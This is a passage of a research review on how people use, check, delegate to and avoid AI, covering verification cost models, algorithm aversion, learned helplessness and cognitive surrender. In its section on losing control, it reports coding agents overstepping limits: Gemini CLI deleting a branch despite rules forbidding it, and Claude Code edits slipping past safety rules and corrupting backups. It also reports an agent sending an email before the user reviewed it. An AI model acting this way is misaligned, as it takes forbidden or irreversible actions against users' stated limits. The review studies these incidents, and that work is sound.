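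People took 90 milliseconds longer to judge advice from the AI than advice from other participants, and 47 milliseconds longer than advice from radiologists. To find out why, the researchers used a model in which evidence for agreeing or disagreeing builds up until it reaches a threshold and the person responds. A response can be slow because evidence builds up slowly or because the threshold is high. In the model, a higher threshold explained the delay, so people seem to have wanted slightly more evidence before accepting or rejecting the AI's advice.

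The evidence for this is much stronger in the experiment with other participants than in the one with radiologists. The probability that the threshold was higher for AI was between 82 and 99 percent for the other participants, depending on the type of decision, and between 31 and 83 percent for the radiologists. A probability of 50 percent would mean no difference.

The extra caution also had little effect on what people decided. They agreed with AI as often as with other participants, and only slightly less often than with radiologists when the advice was correct and the bone was intact (88 percent compared with 92). Van Maanen and colleagues did not measure anxiety. Fear of AI could raise the threshold, but so could uncertainty about its accuracy.

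### When checking seems worth the trouble

A simple calculation shows how the same fear could lead one person to check and another to give up on checking. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that someone can use AI for a task or do it without AI, and that five things matter to her:

- **B** is the time she saves by using AI, here 15 minutes.
- **p** is the chance that the AI's answer is wrong.
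- **L** is the time she loses if a wrong answer gets through, here 100 minutes.
- **c** is the time it takes to check an answer, here 5 minutes.
- **q** is the chance that a check catches an error if there is one.

If she uses the answer without checking it, she can expect to gain B − pL minutes compared with doing the task without AI. If she checks it, she spends c minutes but loses L only when the answer is wrong and the check misses the error, so she can expect to gain B − c − p(1 − q)L.

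| What she believes | Value unchecked | Value checked | If she is free to choose | If she has to use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is wrong 10% of the time, checks catch 80% of errors | 5 | 8 | Uses it and checks | Checks |
| AI is wrong 20% of the time, checks catch 80% | −5 | 6 | Uses it and checks | Checks |
| AI is wrong 20% of the time, checks catch 20% | −5 | −6 | Avoids it | Doesn't check |
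| AI is wrong 60% of the time, checks catch 80% | −45 | −2 | Avoids it | Checks |

Checking is better than not checking when the loss she expects a check to prevent, pqL, is greater than the cost of the check, c. Fear that AI makes mistakes raises p, so by itself it makes checking more attractive. In the second row, that fear turns unchecked use from a gain into a loss, but the AI is still worth using if she checks it. If p rises far enough, as in the last row, even a good check misses too many errors, and she stops using AI unless she has to.

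Someone who also doubts that checks work avoids AI when she can, and when she can't, she uses it without checking. In the third row, she thinks a check would take 5 minutes and save her only 4 on average. She might doubt checks because she doesn't know the subject, or because past checks didn't help, as in learned helplessness. An instruction to be sceptical could therefore make one person check and another avoid AI, depending on what they believe about q.

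The office worker who never opens a chatbot at home and sends its drafts unread at work behaves like the person in the third row, but she might not doubt her ability to check. If checking took 20 minutes instead of 5, because she had other emails to answer within the hour, checked use in the second row would be worth −9 and unchecked use would still be worth −5. She would avoid AI at home and use it unchecked at work even though she believed that checks catch 80 percent of errors.

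The third row also applies only to a fairly narrow range of beliefs. If she thought checks caught 20 percent of errors and AI was wrong 30 percent of the time, checking would be slightly better than not checking (−14 compared with −15), and greater fear would have made her go back to checking. Only someone who thought checks caught one error in 20 or fewer would keep skipping them however unreliable she believed AI to be.

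It isn't clear how many people have so little faith in checking. One medical student in *Integrating AI into undergraduate medical education* worried about being unable to verify whether AI's information was correct. In *When Should I Trust This?*, people rated their uncertainty about how to verify an answer at 2.70 out of 5 on average, slightly below the middle of the scale. Such doubts can be justified, as in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, where a web search was of little help.

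### A fuller model of the same choice

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to delegate a task to AI and how much effort to put into verifying the result. More effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself, which takes time and may also fail.

Huang and colleagues prove that a worker's best choice is always to do the task herself, delegate it to the AI unchecked, or delegate it and check the result. These options correspond to avoidance, unchecked use and checked use in the simpler calculation. The best choice depends on how well she catches the AI's errors and how efficiently she can do the task herself. In their main example, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI only 65 percent, but inefficient workers still delegate because it saves them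 so much effort.

A worker who is slightly worse than a colleague at catching errors may stop using AI altogether, rather than just check its answers a little less. This all-or-nothing response resembles the split that Yazan and colleagues found between people who always looked things up and people who never did, though habit alone would produce the same split.

Two extensions of the model bear on anxiety. In one, workers underestimate the AI's accuracy, as a fearful person might, and more of them do the task themselves. In the other, workers have limited time. Some who would otherwise have avoided AI can no longer do the task by hand, and those who are also poor at catching errors delegate it unchecked. Huang and colleagues thus find both avoidance and reluctant unchecked use without assuming that anyone is irrational. They do not consider workers who underestimate their own ability to catch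 errors, the belief that distinguishes the third row of the table.

Their model also separates the worker's losses from her employer's. If an error harms the employer far more than the worker, it can be sensible for her to skip a check even though this is bad for the employer. In that case, a calm worker may check as little as a resigned one.

To show how one might estimate such quantities, Huang and colleagues use data on a clinician who diagnosed 38 cases with and without AI. They infer that the clinician caught about 9 percent of the AI's errors. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a difference of one case between the AI alone (14 correct) and the clinician using it (15 correct).

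The simpler calculation ignores the time a person would need to redo the task after catching an error. If she lost the 15 minutes that AI had saved her, checking would be worth 6.8 minutes instead of 8 in the first row and 3.6 instead of 6 in the second, which would not change her choice. The calculation also assumes that checking never leads her to reject a right answer and that every answer is equally risky, although many people say they check more when the stakes are high.

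Anxiety could also change how worthwhile checking feels. Five more minutes spent going over an AI's answer may feel much longer to someone who finds AI unpleasant. But a check may be worth doing for someone who can't relax until she has made sure, even if she hardly ever finds a mistake.

Finally, someone who doubts herself may value doing the task without AI at less than zero. Suppose the person in the third row expects to lose 10 minutes to her own mistakes when working alone. Unchecked use, at −5, is now her best option even when she is free to choose. She fears AI as much as before and has no more faith in checking, but her self-doubt leads her to use AI without checking it instead of avoiding it.

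## Perceived control, delegation and rejection of AI advice

Someone who sends an AI-drafted email unread has let the AI decide what it says. When people worry about losing control to AI, they may mean small cases like this or something much larger. Three kinds of control are at issue:

- **Control over a decision** means having the final say on one choice, such as whether to accept a recommendation.
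- **Control over an agent** means being able to predict, limit and stop what an AI system does on one's behalf.
- **Society's control over AI** means that voters and governments can decide how AI is used and change their minds later.

A person can have one of these without the others. The office worker, for example, may approve every email her software drafts and still feel that nobody controls how AI develops.

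The best evidence that control changes behaviour comes from experiments in which researchers gave some people control over a decision, withheld it from others and recorded what they chose. Studies of AI agents mostly record how people react after an agent has acted, and studies of society's control over AI mostly record opinions.

### Two opposed predictions

Suppose the office worker's firm is laying people off and her landlord is selling her flat, so she feels she has little control over her life. One prediction is that she will reject AI to regain some control, for example by insisting on writing her own emails.

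Compensatory control theory predicts the opposite. It holds that people need to believe the world is orderly, and that those who lack personal control put more faith in outside systems that seem to provide order. Someone who feels little control over her life might therefore gladly let an AI that seems competent plan her week.

The original evidence for the theory comes from *God and the Government* (Kay et al., 2008). In three experiments, lowering people's sense of personal control led them to defend outside systems more, for example by expressing stronger belief in a God who controls events. In another experiment, challenging the usefulness of outside systems led people to overestimate their own control. In data from 67 countries, lower personal control went with more support for government control.

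The result about God has not held up well. *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2018) reports a repeat of the experiment with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States, which Kay helped carry out. Threatening people's sense of control did not make them believe more strongly in a controlling God. *God and the government*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists this as the only attempt to repeat the 2008 study and records it as failed.

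The replication did not test support for government. Government is more comparable to AI than God is, because people expect government and AI to carry out practical tasks and can see them fail. The theory may therefore still be right about AI, but its best-known experimental result is doubtful.

Even if the theory is right, it doesn't predict that people who fear AI will rely on it. An outside system can make up for lost control only if it seems orderly, so AI won't reassure someone who fears it because it is unpredictable. The theory would more plausibly predict reliance among people who feel powerless for other reasons and think AI is competent.

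### People with little control over their lives

Interviews with heavy users offer some support for this. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Google, which makes one of the chatbots, funded the study. People whose lives were unpredictable tended to use chatbots with fewer limits and for more sensitive matters.

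Angela, an American, worked several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family. She described her chatbot as her personal trainer, nutritionist, adviser and "big sister". Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with plenty of friends, mostly used his for administrative work, proofreading and looking things up.

Compensatory control theory would predict this difference, but the users explained their behaviour differently, saying that AI made them better able to run their own lives. One parent who had used it to learn about support for an autistic son no longer felt "out of control". By their account, people use AI to regain personal control rather than to replace it. People with little support may also ask a chatbot more because they have nobody else to ask.

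Participants who lacked confidence in their own judgment also tended to defer more to AI. One of them, Lila, kept revising her work emails with ChatGPT because she assumed that anything it wrote was better than what she could write. Similarly, in the experiments by Colombatto and colleagues, less confident people were more likely to ask for ChatGPT's plan.

Elsa, a German actor and writer, felt she couldn't stop what AI would do to society, and most participants were very sceptical about its effects, but they did not plan to change how they used it. All of them used AI daily, so the interviews can't show whether feeling powerless had led other people to avoid it.

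Psychologists also study locus of control, or whether people think what happens to them depends mainly on their own actions (internal) or on luck and other people (external). If people rely on algorithms to make up for a lack of control, those with a less internal locus of control should rely on them more.

Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Resistance or compliance?*, found a hint of the reverse. They showed all the students random items, but told some of them that an algorithm had chosen the items and told the others the truth. Among the 68 students in the analysis, those who believed an algorithm had chosen the items gave higher ratings to statements such as "I want to see more materials". When students were looking for a film to show their class, part of this effect seemed to come from feeling more powerful and more in control.

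This evidence is weak. The ratings measured liking more than obedience, and the effect on feelings of power just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). At least one printed average must be wrong, because the algorithm group's overall average (5.36) is lower than its average for either task (5.83 and 5.44). Moreover, See and colleagues found that people with more power took less advice.

### Rejecting algorithms that make mistakes

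The best-known experiments on rejecting algorithms examine how people respond to an algorithm's mistakes. *Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five experiments in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. In one task, the forecasts predicted business students' performance from their applications. Participants first saw practice forecasts, and how far off they were, from the model, a human, both or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model or the human.

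People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it beat the human. Human forecasts had 15 to 29 percent more error than the model's in the task about business students, and nearly twice as much in a task about airline passengers.

Participants lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made similar mistakes. They were overreacting to evidence about the model's accuracy, which is different from trying to regain control. An anxious person might overreact more, but the experiments did not test that.

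Dietvorst and colleagues tested control more directly in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants estimated how well high-school students had done on a maths test, and could base their answers on a model or rely entirely on their own judgment. The researchers told them the model was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. About a third chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points.

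A second experiment varied how much participants could adjust the model's forecasts. About 70 percent chose to use the model whether the limit was 10, 5 or 2 points, compared with just under half of those who couldn't adjust its forecasts at all. Participants who could make adjustments also forecast more accurately, because more of them used the model.

Some of this preference can be explained without a need for control. A person who can adjust a forecast can also leave it alone, so an adjustable model should be at least as useful to her as a fixed one. But if usefulness were the only reason, people should have preferred a limit of 10 points to a limit of 2, which can do little to correct an average error of 17.5. People seem to have wanted some say in the result, and a very small say was enough. An anxious person might find a small say as reassuring as a larger one, although it would hardly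 protect her from the model's errors.

Other experiments found that people can prefer advice from algorithms to advice from other people. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) had participants guess a stranger's weight from a photograph, then revise the guess after receiving advice. Participants who believed the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way toward it on average, compared with 30% for those who believed the same advice came from other people. The preference was weaker when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. People may therefore be less reluctant to follow a machine than to give up their own judgment.

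### How people weigh control against benefit

In many earlier comparisons, participants were told more about the human than about the algorithm. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, described both in equal detail and then asked people which they preferred. The researchers randomly varied how good a result each one offered and whether the participant would have the final say.

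The expected return was 3 or 21 percent in the two investing experiments, and the accuracy of the match was 75 or 95 percent in the dating experiment. The table adds the effect of what the human offered to the effect of what the algorithm offered. The preference scale runs from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), and 4 is neutral.

| Experiment | People | Average preference | Variation explained by benefit | Variation explained by control |
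|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 211 | 3.75 | 46% | 3% |
| Investment of a real £1 | 210 | 4.09 | 46% | Under 1% |
| Imagined dating service | 210 | 3.50 | 18% | 28% |

(The article's summary gives a total of 841 people, but these samples add up to 631. The difference is exactly 210, so the summary may count an experiment that the article leaves out.)

The experiments showed little sign of a general aversion to algorithms. Only the dating experiment found a statistically significant preference for the human, and it was small. People's average preference was 5.55, clearly in favour of the algorithm, when only the algorithm gave them the final say over whom to date, and 2.22 when only the human did.

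People also valued control about equally whether they were dealing with a human or an algorithm. They didn't want a human matchmaker to choose their date either. This counts against the idea that people have a special need to regain control from machines.

Schaap and colleagues conclude that the importance of control depends on the subject matter. That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in the size of the benefit offered. A return of 21 percent is seven times a return of 3 percent, whereas matching with 95 percent accuracy is only somewhat better than matching with 75 percent accuracy. If the dating service had offered a larger improvement, control might have mattered less there too.

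The experiment with real money is also weak evidence about important decisions, because the two returns on £1 differed by 18 pence and someone with no say over the investment had very little to lose. The researchers did not measure anxiety in any of the experiments. Frightened people might care more about control, and so reject an algorithm that decides for them but accept one that only advises.

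### When society seems to be losing control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, had 1,198 people in the UK read about how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail. Human officials did the work in some versions, and AI did it with clear benefits in others. The remaining versions described the same benefits but added a risk: that the state could no longer manage without AI, that people couldn't effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

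People's sense that the country was losing control averaged 4.14 out of 7 when officials did the work, about 4.5 when AI did it and the description mentioned only benefits, and about 5.4 when the description included a risk. After reading about a risk, between 65.6 and 70.5 percent wanted the state to use less AI.

The version with benefits alone raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 but also increased the sense of lost control. People can therefore trust an institution more because it uses AI and still feel they have less influence over it.

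Wuttke and colleagues measured opinions but did not ask anyone to choose between an AI service and a human one. Someone who wants the government to use less AI may still file her taxes through an AI system if it pays her refund the next day. The descriptions also gave people reasons to object to AI, and those reasons, rather than a sense of lost control, may have changed their minds. In the United States, more people have taken up chatbots even as opinion of AI has worsened, which suggests that such opinions have only a limited effect on personal use.

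### Delegation when trust is low

If fear makes people surrender control, we would expect some people to delegate to AI systems they don't trust. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) studied trust and delegation together in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*. They recruited 56 people from a technical university in Milan, mostly computer science students. Each participant watched seven short videos of everyday activities, answered a question about each one and then saw an AI's answer.

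After each answer, participants rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 4. They also said whether, for a similar video, they would reject its help, use it and check the result, or delegate the task fully. Across 392 trials, they chose to use the help and check the result in 58.7 percent, reject the help in 29.1 percent and delegate fully in 12.2 percent.

| Trust in the AI | Trials | Reject | Use and check | Delegate fully |
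|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low or middling (0 to 2) | 175 | 88 (50%) | 84 (48%) | 3 (2%) |
| High (3 or 4) | 217 | 26 (12%) | 146 (67%) | 45 (21%) |

Participants fully delegated to the AI only three times when their trust was low or middling, and in two of those cases it was at the midpoint of the scale. When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a less guarded option were about 15 times higher. Participants still wanted to check or reject the AI's work in 79 percent of the high-trust trials.

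This is evidence against the idea that distrustful people readily hand over control, at least when they have a free choice. But the participants only had to say they would check, which is easier than checking. They also had no deadline and knew a lot about AI, so the study could not have detected people like the office worker, who delegates because she is short of time.

Participants also became more willing to delegate over time. Their odds of choosing a less guarded option rose by about 22 percent with each video (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 45 percent), which would more than triple the odds over seven videos, but the estimate is imprecise. Their trust did not rise to match. The cause could be familiarity or fatigue, either of which could lead people to give up control gradually without being afraid.

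### Regret after delegating to an agent

Agents can act before the user sees what they are about to do. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The five tasks included finding a payment deadline, planning a schedule, checking an assignment before submission, and writing and sending an email to a professor.

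The agent sent the email without showing it to the students first. All 20 named this as a risk or a source of confusion, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. On a scale from 1 to 5, their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. Trust was 3.10 for the email and at least 3.80 for the other tasks.

Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which the user thinks the agent did the job well enough but wishes it had asked first. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the email.

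The importance of the task doesn't seem to explain students' regret. Submitting the wrong assignment could harm a student more than sending a clumsy email, but in the assignment task the agent only gave advice, which the student could check before acting on it. An email reaches someone else and can't be taken back. Students also rated the agent's work on the email least successful (3.70, compared with at least 4.30 for the other four tasks), so some of their regret may have been about quality.

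The researchers had told the students to have the agent send the email, so the students did not choose to hand over control. Their regret shows that people can delegate an action and still expect to approve its last step. None said they would refuse to use the agent again, but 9 of the 20 would use it only for low-risk personal tasks. Only 6 percent of the 64 students who answered a screening survey preferred to delegate fully.

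### Losing control without meaning to

Experienced users may hand over more control than they realise. Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, examined 30 incidents reported publicly by users of the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI. In one, a developer had written rules forbidding Gemini CLI to delete branches (separate lines of work on a program). The tool listed 14 such rules as active and then deleted a branch twice.

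Only three of the incidents were outright failures like this. In 17, a safeguard worked as designed, but the user couldn't see what it covered. One Claude Code user's safety rules loaded only when the agent opened files in a particular way. The agent edited files another way, and a corrupted file reached the user's backups. In five more incidents, the user had relied on a written instruction as if the software would enforce it.

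In 16 of the 30 incidents, the user noticed the problem only after damage had occurred. No user noticed before the agent acted, but this is partly a result of how Yan chose the cases, because a user who stops a bad command in time usually has no incident to report. Yan selected well-documented cases and was the only person who coded them, so the counts do not measure how often agents cause such problems.

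These users delegated because they thought they were still in control. They had set rules, written instructions or read the documentation, and expected those limits to hold. More anxiety might have made them test their safeguards, or add more rules that they wrongly believed would work.

### Whether frightened people hand over control

None of these studies raised people's fear of AI and then measured how much they delegated. But they do make it less likely that people who fear or distrust AI find relief in letting it decide. Chiatti and colleagues' participants rarely wanted to delegate to an AI they didn't trust. In Yan's cases, the users who described changing their habits became more guarded. Some added automatic checks on what the agent could write, and one refused to press "Continue" without knowing what the agent would do next.

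A frightened person might still hand over control to AI because she is short of time or doubts her own ability. A medical student who took part in Beacock and colleagues' research kept using a chatbot after finding that it had invented a figure in its investment advice. "It isn't supposed to be reliable," he said. He wasn't frightened, but his case shows that low trust doesn't always make people stop using AI.

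The two explanations predict different responses to an offer of control. Someone who finds relief in letting AI decide should turn down a chance to review its work even if she has plenty of time, whereas someone who delegates because she is short of time should accept once her deadline has passed. Someone who has learned from experience that her efforts make no difference might also turn down the chance, but out of helplessness rather than faith in the AI.

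## Learned helplessness: whether users stop checking because it seems useless

A user who corrects mistakes in the output of her company's AI software, sees the same mistakes return the next day, and stops checking may have learned that checking is useless. Psychologists call this learned helplessness if she goes on to give up where effort would help. A user who stops checking because fifty AI answers all turned out to be correct has instead learned that checking is seldom needed.

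Learned helplessness is one possible reason people who fear AI's mistakes might still not check for them. The evidence for it comes mostly from experiments on animals, and hardly anyone has tested it in people using AI.

### The experiments with dogs

In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) studied 24 dogs in three groups of eight. They strapped the dogs in two of the groups into a hammock and gave each dog 64 electric shocks. Dogs in the escape group could end a shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Dogs in the "yoked" group received shocks of the same strength and average length, but pressing the panel did nothing. The third group received no shocks at this stage.

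A day later, the researchers put each dog in a box with two compartments. The lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor unless the dog had jumped over a shoulder-high barrier to the other side. Jumping after the shock began ended it. Each dog had ten trials.

| Earlier experience | Average number of failures to escape (of 10) | Dogs that failed 9 or 10 times |
|---|---|---|
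| Shock they could end | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Same shock, no way to end it | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No shock | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

Without the escape group, nobody could have told whether pain, exhaustion or lack of control had made the yoked dogs passive. The dogs in the escape group had been through much the same shocks and did about as well as dogs that had received none. The important difference was whether a dog's actions had made any difference to the shock. (The researchers dropped two dogs that never learned to press the panel, which might have left the escape group with better learners. One of them later escaped normally in the box, and the other was too ill to test.)

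In a second experiment, dogs that had learned to jump the barrier still jumped it after a session of inescapable shock. Dogs whose first shocks in the box had been inescapable were not protected, so earlier success, rather than familiarity with the box, had protected the first group.

Hiroto (1974) found the same effect in people. According to *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025), he tested 96 students with an unpleasant noise. Those who could not stop the noise at first were later slower to escape it and tried less often than the other two groups. Students who generally believed that luck or other people determined what happened to them became more helpless, as did those who were told that the task depended on chance.

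Hiroto and Seligman (1975) showed that helplessness can carry over from one kind of task to another. Inescapable noise made people worse at solving anagrams, and unsolvable problems made them worse at escaping noise. This result is the most relevant to AI because checking an answer takes mental effort.

### Passivity as the default

Seligman and Maier at first concluded that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. In 2016 they reversed the theory. They now hold that animals automatically become passive in response to prolonged unpleasant events, but can learn that they have control. On this view, the dogs in the escape group learned that they could stop the shock, which prevented the passivity.

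*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes the evidence, which comes mostly from rats. Prolonged shock strongly activates serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem, which inhibits escape and increases fear. When a rat can stop the shock by turning a wheel, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and quiets those cells. Rats with that part of the cortex silenced still learned to turn the wheel, but later behaved as if they had never had control. Rats without control later escaped normally if researchers had activated the same area during the shocks.

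An older result also fits the revised theory. Dogs paralysed by a drug during inescapable shocks became passive too, although they had no chance to try anything and fail.

The theory still has gaps. Being able to stop the shock did not protect female rats. The passivity usually lasts only two or three days, although five of Seligman and Maier's six most helpless dogs failed every trial again a week later. *Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, a commentary on the revision, argues that the evidence for it is still insufficient.

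The original theory implies that the harm to an AI user would come from failed checks. Under the revised theory, long and frustrating experience would make her passive unless she had learned that her efforts could work, so a few early successes might protect her. But a wrong answer from a chatbot is far milder than an electric shock and may not provoke the same response.

In the research on rats, those that could stop the shock had as large a stress-hormone response as those that couldn't, but only the rats without control became passive. Uncontrollable shock also made rats more fearful afterwards. If people respond similarly, futile effort could make someone both more anxious about AI and less inclined to check it. Anxiety and checking would then be negatively correlated, as Zhang and An found, even if neither caused the other.

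### What helplessness would mean for an AI user

Baratta and colleagues define control by comparing two probabilities. An animal has no control over an outcome if the outcome is equally likely whether or not it acts. For someone checking AI answers, the comparison would be:

control = P(final answer is right, if she checks) − P(final answer is right, if she doesn't)

Suppose that an AI is right 80 percent of the time, and that checking lets a user find and fix three quarters of its errors. Her final answers will be right 95 percent of the time if she checks and 80 percent if she doesn't, so her control is 15 percentage points. If her corrections never take effect, her control is zero.

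She shows learned helplessness about checking only if three things are true:

- She has repeatedly made an effort that changed nothing.
- She has come to believe that the effort is useless.
- She gives up in a situation where the effort would work.

*Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, a 2025 review, describes learned helplessness as a perceived lack of control even though control might still be possible. This rules out many people who might seem helpless. If a bank's software discards every correction, an employee who stops making them is right that they have no effect. She is helpless only if she still makes none after the bank installs a program that accepts them. An office worker who sends AI drafts unread because she is short of time, and who has no known history of failed checks, doesn't qualify either.

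People can also give up on getting a system corrected but keep checking its output. A worker may decide that reporting errors to the software company is a waste of time, yet still read every draft and fix the mistakes herself.

### An experiment that would test it

Researchers could adapt the three-group design of the dog experiment to AI. In the first stage, one group would answer 40 questions with an AI that was wrong on 12 of them. They could open a source to check any answer, and their corrections would count towards a cash bonus.

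Each person in the yoked group would be paired with someone in the first group. She would see the same questions, AI answers and sources as her partner, but the experimenters would record her partner's final answers instead of hers, so she would get her partner's results and bonus whatever she did. A third group would spend the time on an unrelated task without AI.

In the second stage, all participants would use a different AI system, and the researchers would tell them that their own corrections now counted. Each check would take 20 seconds and reveal any error. The researchers would ask participants how many errors they expected to catch, then record how often they opened the source.

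Both partners in each pair would have seen the AI make the same mistakes, so if the yoked group checked less in the second stage, it wouldn't be because they had seen a more accurate AI. The table gives some possible results, with invented percentages for the share of answers each group checks.

| Checks had worked | Checks had changed nothing | No earlier AI task | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
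| 60% | 30% | 60% | Learned helplessness |
| 30% | 30% | 60% | Using a faulty AI put people off checking, whether or not their checks worked |
| 60% | 30% | 30% | People check little to begin with, and success taught one group to check more |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | Futile checks did no lasting harm |

Both the original and the revised theory predict the top row. To find out whether anxiety contributes, the researchers could have half of each group read an alarming article about AI beforehand. The article should cover a topic such as job losses, because one about wrong answers would also give people a reason to check. If futile checks reduced later checking more among those who had read the article, that would mean fear makes people more prone to helplessness.

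Nobody appears to have published an experiment like this. *The psychological mechanisms and behavioral determinants of academic integrity* also notes that direct evidence linking learned helplessness to AI use is limited.

### Surveys and reports from the workplace

Two surveys from 2026 found that students who felt more helpless used AI more or depended on it more. *AI dependency and academic motivation in higher education* (Cui and Khan, 2026) surveyed 457 Chinese university students and found a correlation of 0.58 between dependence on AI and helplessness. *Academic self-perceptions and AI use among health professions students* (Ayyildiz, 2026) surveyed 650 students in Türkiye and found a correlation of 0.34 between helplessness and how often they used AI for their studies. AI use was slightly more strongly correlated with students' loneliness in their studies (0.39).

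Cui and Khan argue that students can become helpless through success. If AI keeps earning a student good marks, she may conclude that her own effort has nothing to do with them. They present this as a new idea, but the early theory similarly predicted that animals given food whatever they did would later find it harder to learn to work for it.

It is debatable whether this applies to the student, since she controls the result by asking for an essay, though not by studying. Students who already think studying is pointless may also be more willing to let AI do their work.

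Both surveys measured helplessness about studying, such as whether students felt that their results don't improve no matter how hard they work. Neither measured whether students checked AI's answers, and a student who expects to fail her exams could still check a chatbot's answers line by line.

In UXmatters' *Learned Helplessness in AI-Assisted Work* (2026), Victor Yocco, a researcher at the software company ServiceNow, writes that workers stop trying to influence AI tools that ignore their corrections, never respond to error reports and have no settings to adjust. Managers may mistake this for satisfaction, because workers who have given up overrule the AI as rarely as workers who are happy with it.

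This is plausible, but Yocco bases it on his own interviews and does not say how many people he interviewed or how he chose them. He also reports that some helpless users keep private spreadsheets and compare AI's output with their own notes, so they are still checking the system even though they have given up on changing it. If the tools do ignore corrections, workers are right to stop making them.

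A company could test the claim by using its records to find workers who overrule the AI less and less often even though it has become no more accurate, then giving a random half of them a version that remembers corrections. If they started correcting it as soon as they noticed the change, giving up on corrections earlier had been sensible. If many of them still didn't correct it after seeing a correction take effect, that would look more like helplessness. Some of the yoked dogs likewise escaped the shock once by jumping the barrier, then went back to enduring it.

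### Saving effort when AI is usually right

People have other reasons to stop checking, and the simplest is that AI is accurate enough. In the earlier calculation of when a check is worth the time, a five-minute check that catches 80 percent of errors saves 20 minutes on average if AI is wrong a quarter of the time, but less than one minute if it is wrong one time in a hundred.

The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 CVs. He gave some recruiters an AI with about 85 percent accuracy and others one with about 75 percent, and told them which they had. Recruiters with the less accurate AI spent longer on each application and did better overall than those with the more accurate one, who worked faster and relied on it more.

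This can be explained without fear or lack of control. The recruiters with the better AI probably put in too little effort, but they had no reason to think more effort would be useless. People like them would likely start checking again if the AI got worse or mistakes became more serious. Someone who had learned helplessness would still not check, because she wouldn't expect it to help.

### Accepting answers without thinking

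Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) contrasts this with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands a narrow task to a tool, such as arithmetic to a calculator, but stays in charge of the reasoning.

Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, reports three experiments by Shaw and Nave. In the first, 440 people tried seven logic puzzles in which the intuitive answer is wrong. Some worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set to give confident wrong answers to some puzzles. People who consulted it followed its advice more than 90 percent of the time when it was correct and about 80 percent of the time when it was wrong.

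People working alone solved about 46 percent of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71 percent when it was right and about 31 percent when it was wrong. At those rates, having the chatbot would raise a person's average score if it was right on more than about 38 percent of the puzzles. Surrender can therefore improve results on average, although people do much worse when the AI is wrong.

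In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants received a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on their answers. They rejected 42 percent of the wrong advice, while the other half rejected 20 percent. Because the bonus and the feedback came together, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

These people don't seem to have been helpless. A helpless person expects her efforts to fail, but these people chose whether to consult the chatbot, and having it made them more confident even when it was wrong. People who trusted technology more were also more likely to follow wrong advice. If fear of AI lowers trust, it would prevent surrender more often than cause it.

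The extra confidence can hide the problem. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) argues that this confidence helps explain why programming teams that rely on AI overestimate how well they understand their software.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that wrong AI advice made people less willing to admit they didn't know an answer, even when the researchers paid them for accuracy. Someone who had given up would probably say "I don't know" more often. But the AI was almost always wrong, and the researchers did not measure whether people checked its advice.

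However, distress can also come after people stop checking. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students described how they stopped evaluating what AI produced, then felt ashamed of relying on it and frustrated when it was confidently wrong. One student let AI write parts of a program they had never built before, and it changed so much at once that they found it hard to tell whether it was on the right track.

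The researchers think these feelings gave the students less reason to stop relying on AI. This comes closer to helplessness, since the students were losing control of their own projects. But they seem to have stopped judging AI's work before they became distressed, so the distress can't explain why they stopped, though it might explain why they didn't start again.

### Giving up sooner after AI help ends

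*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on what happens when people lose access to AI. Participants worked on problems either alone or with a chatbot that could give them the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers weren't penalized, so skipping was a sign that they didn't want to try.

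| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
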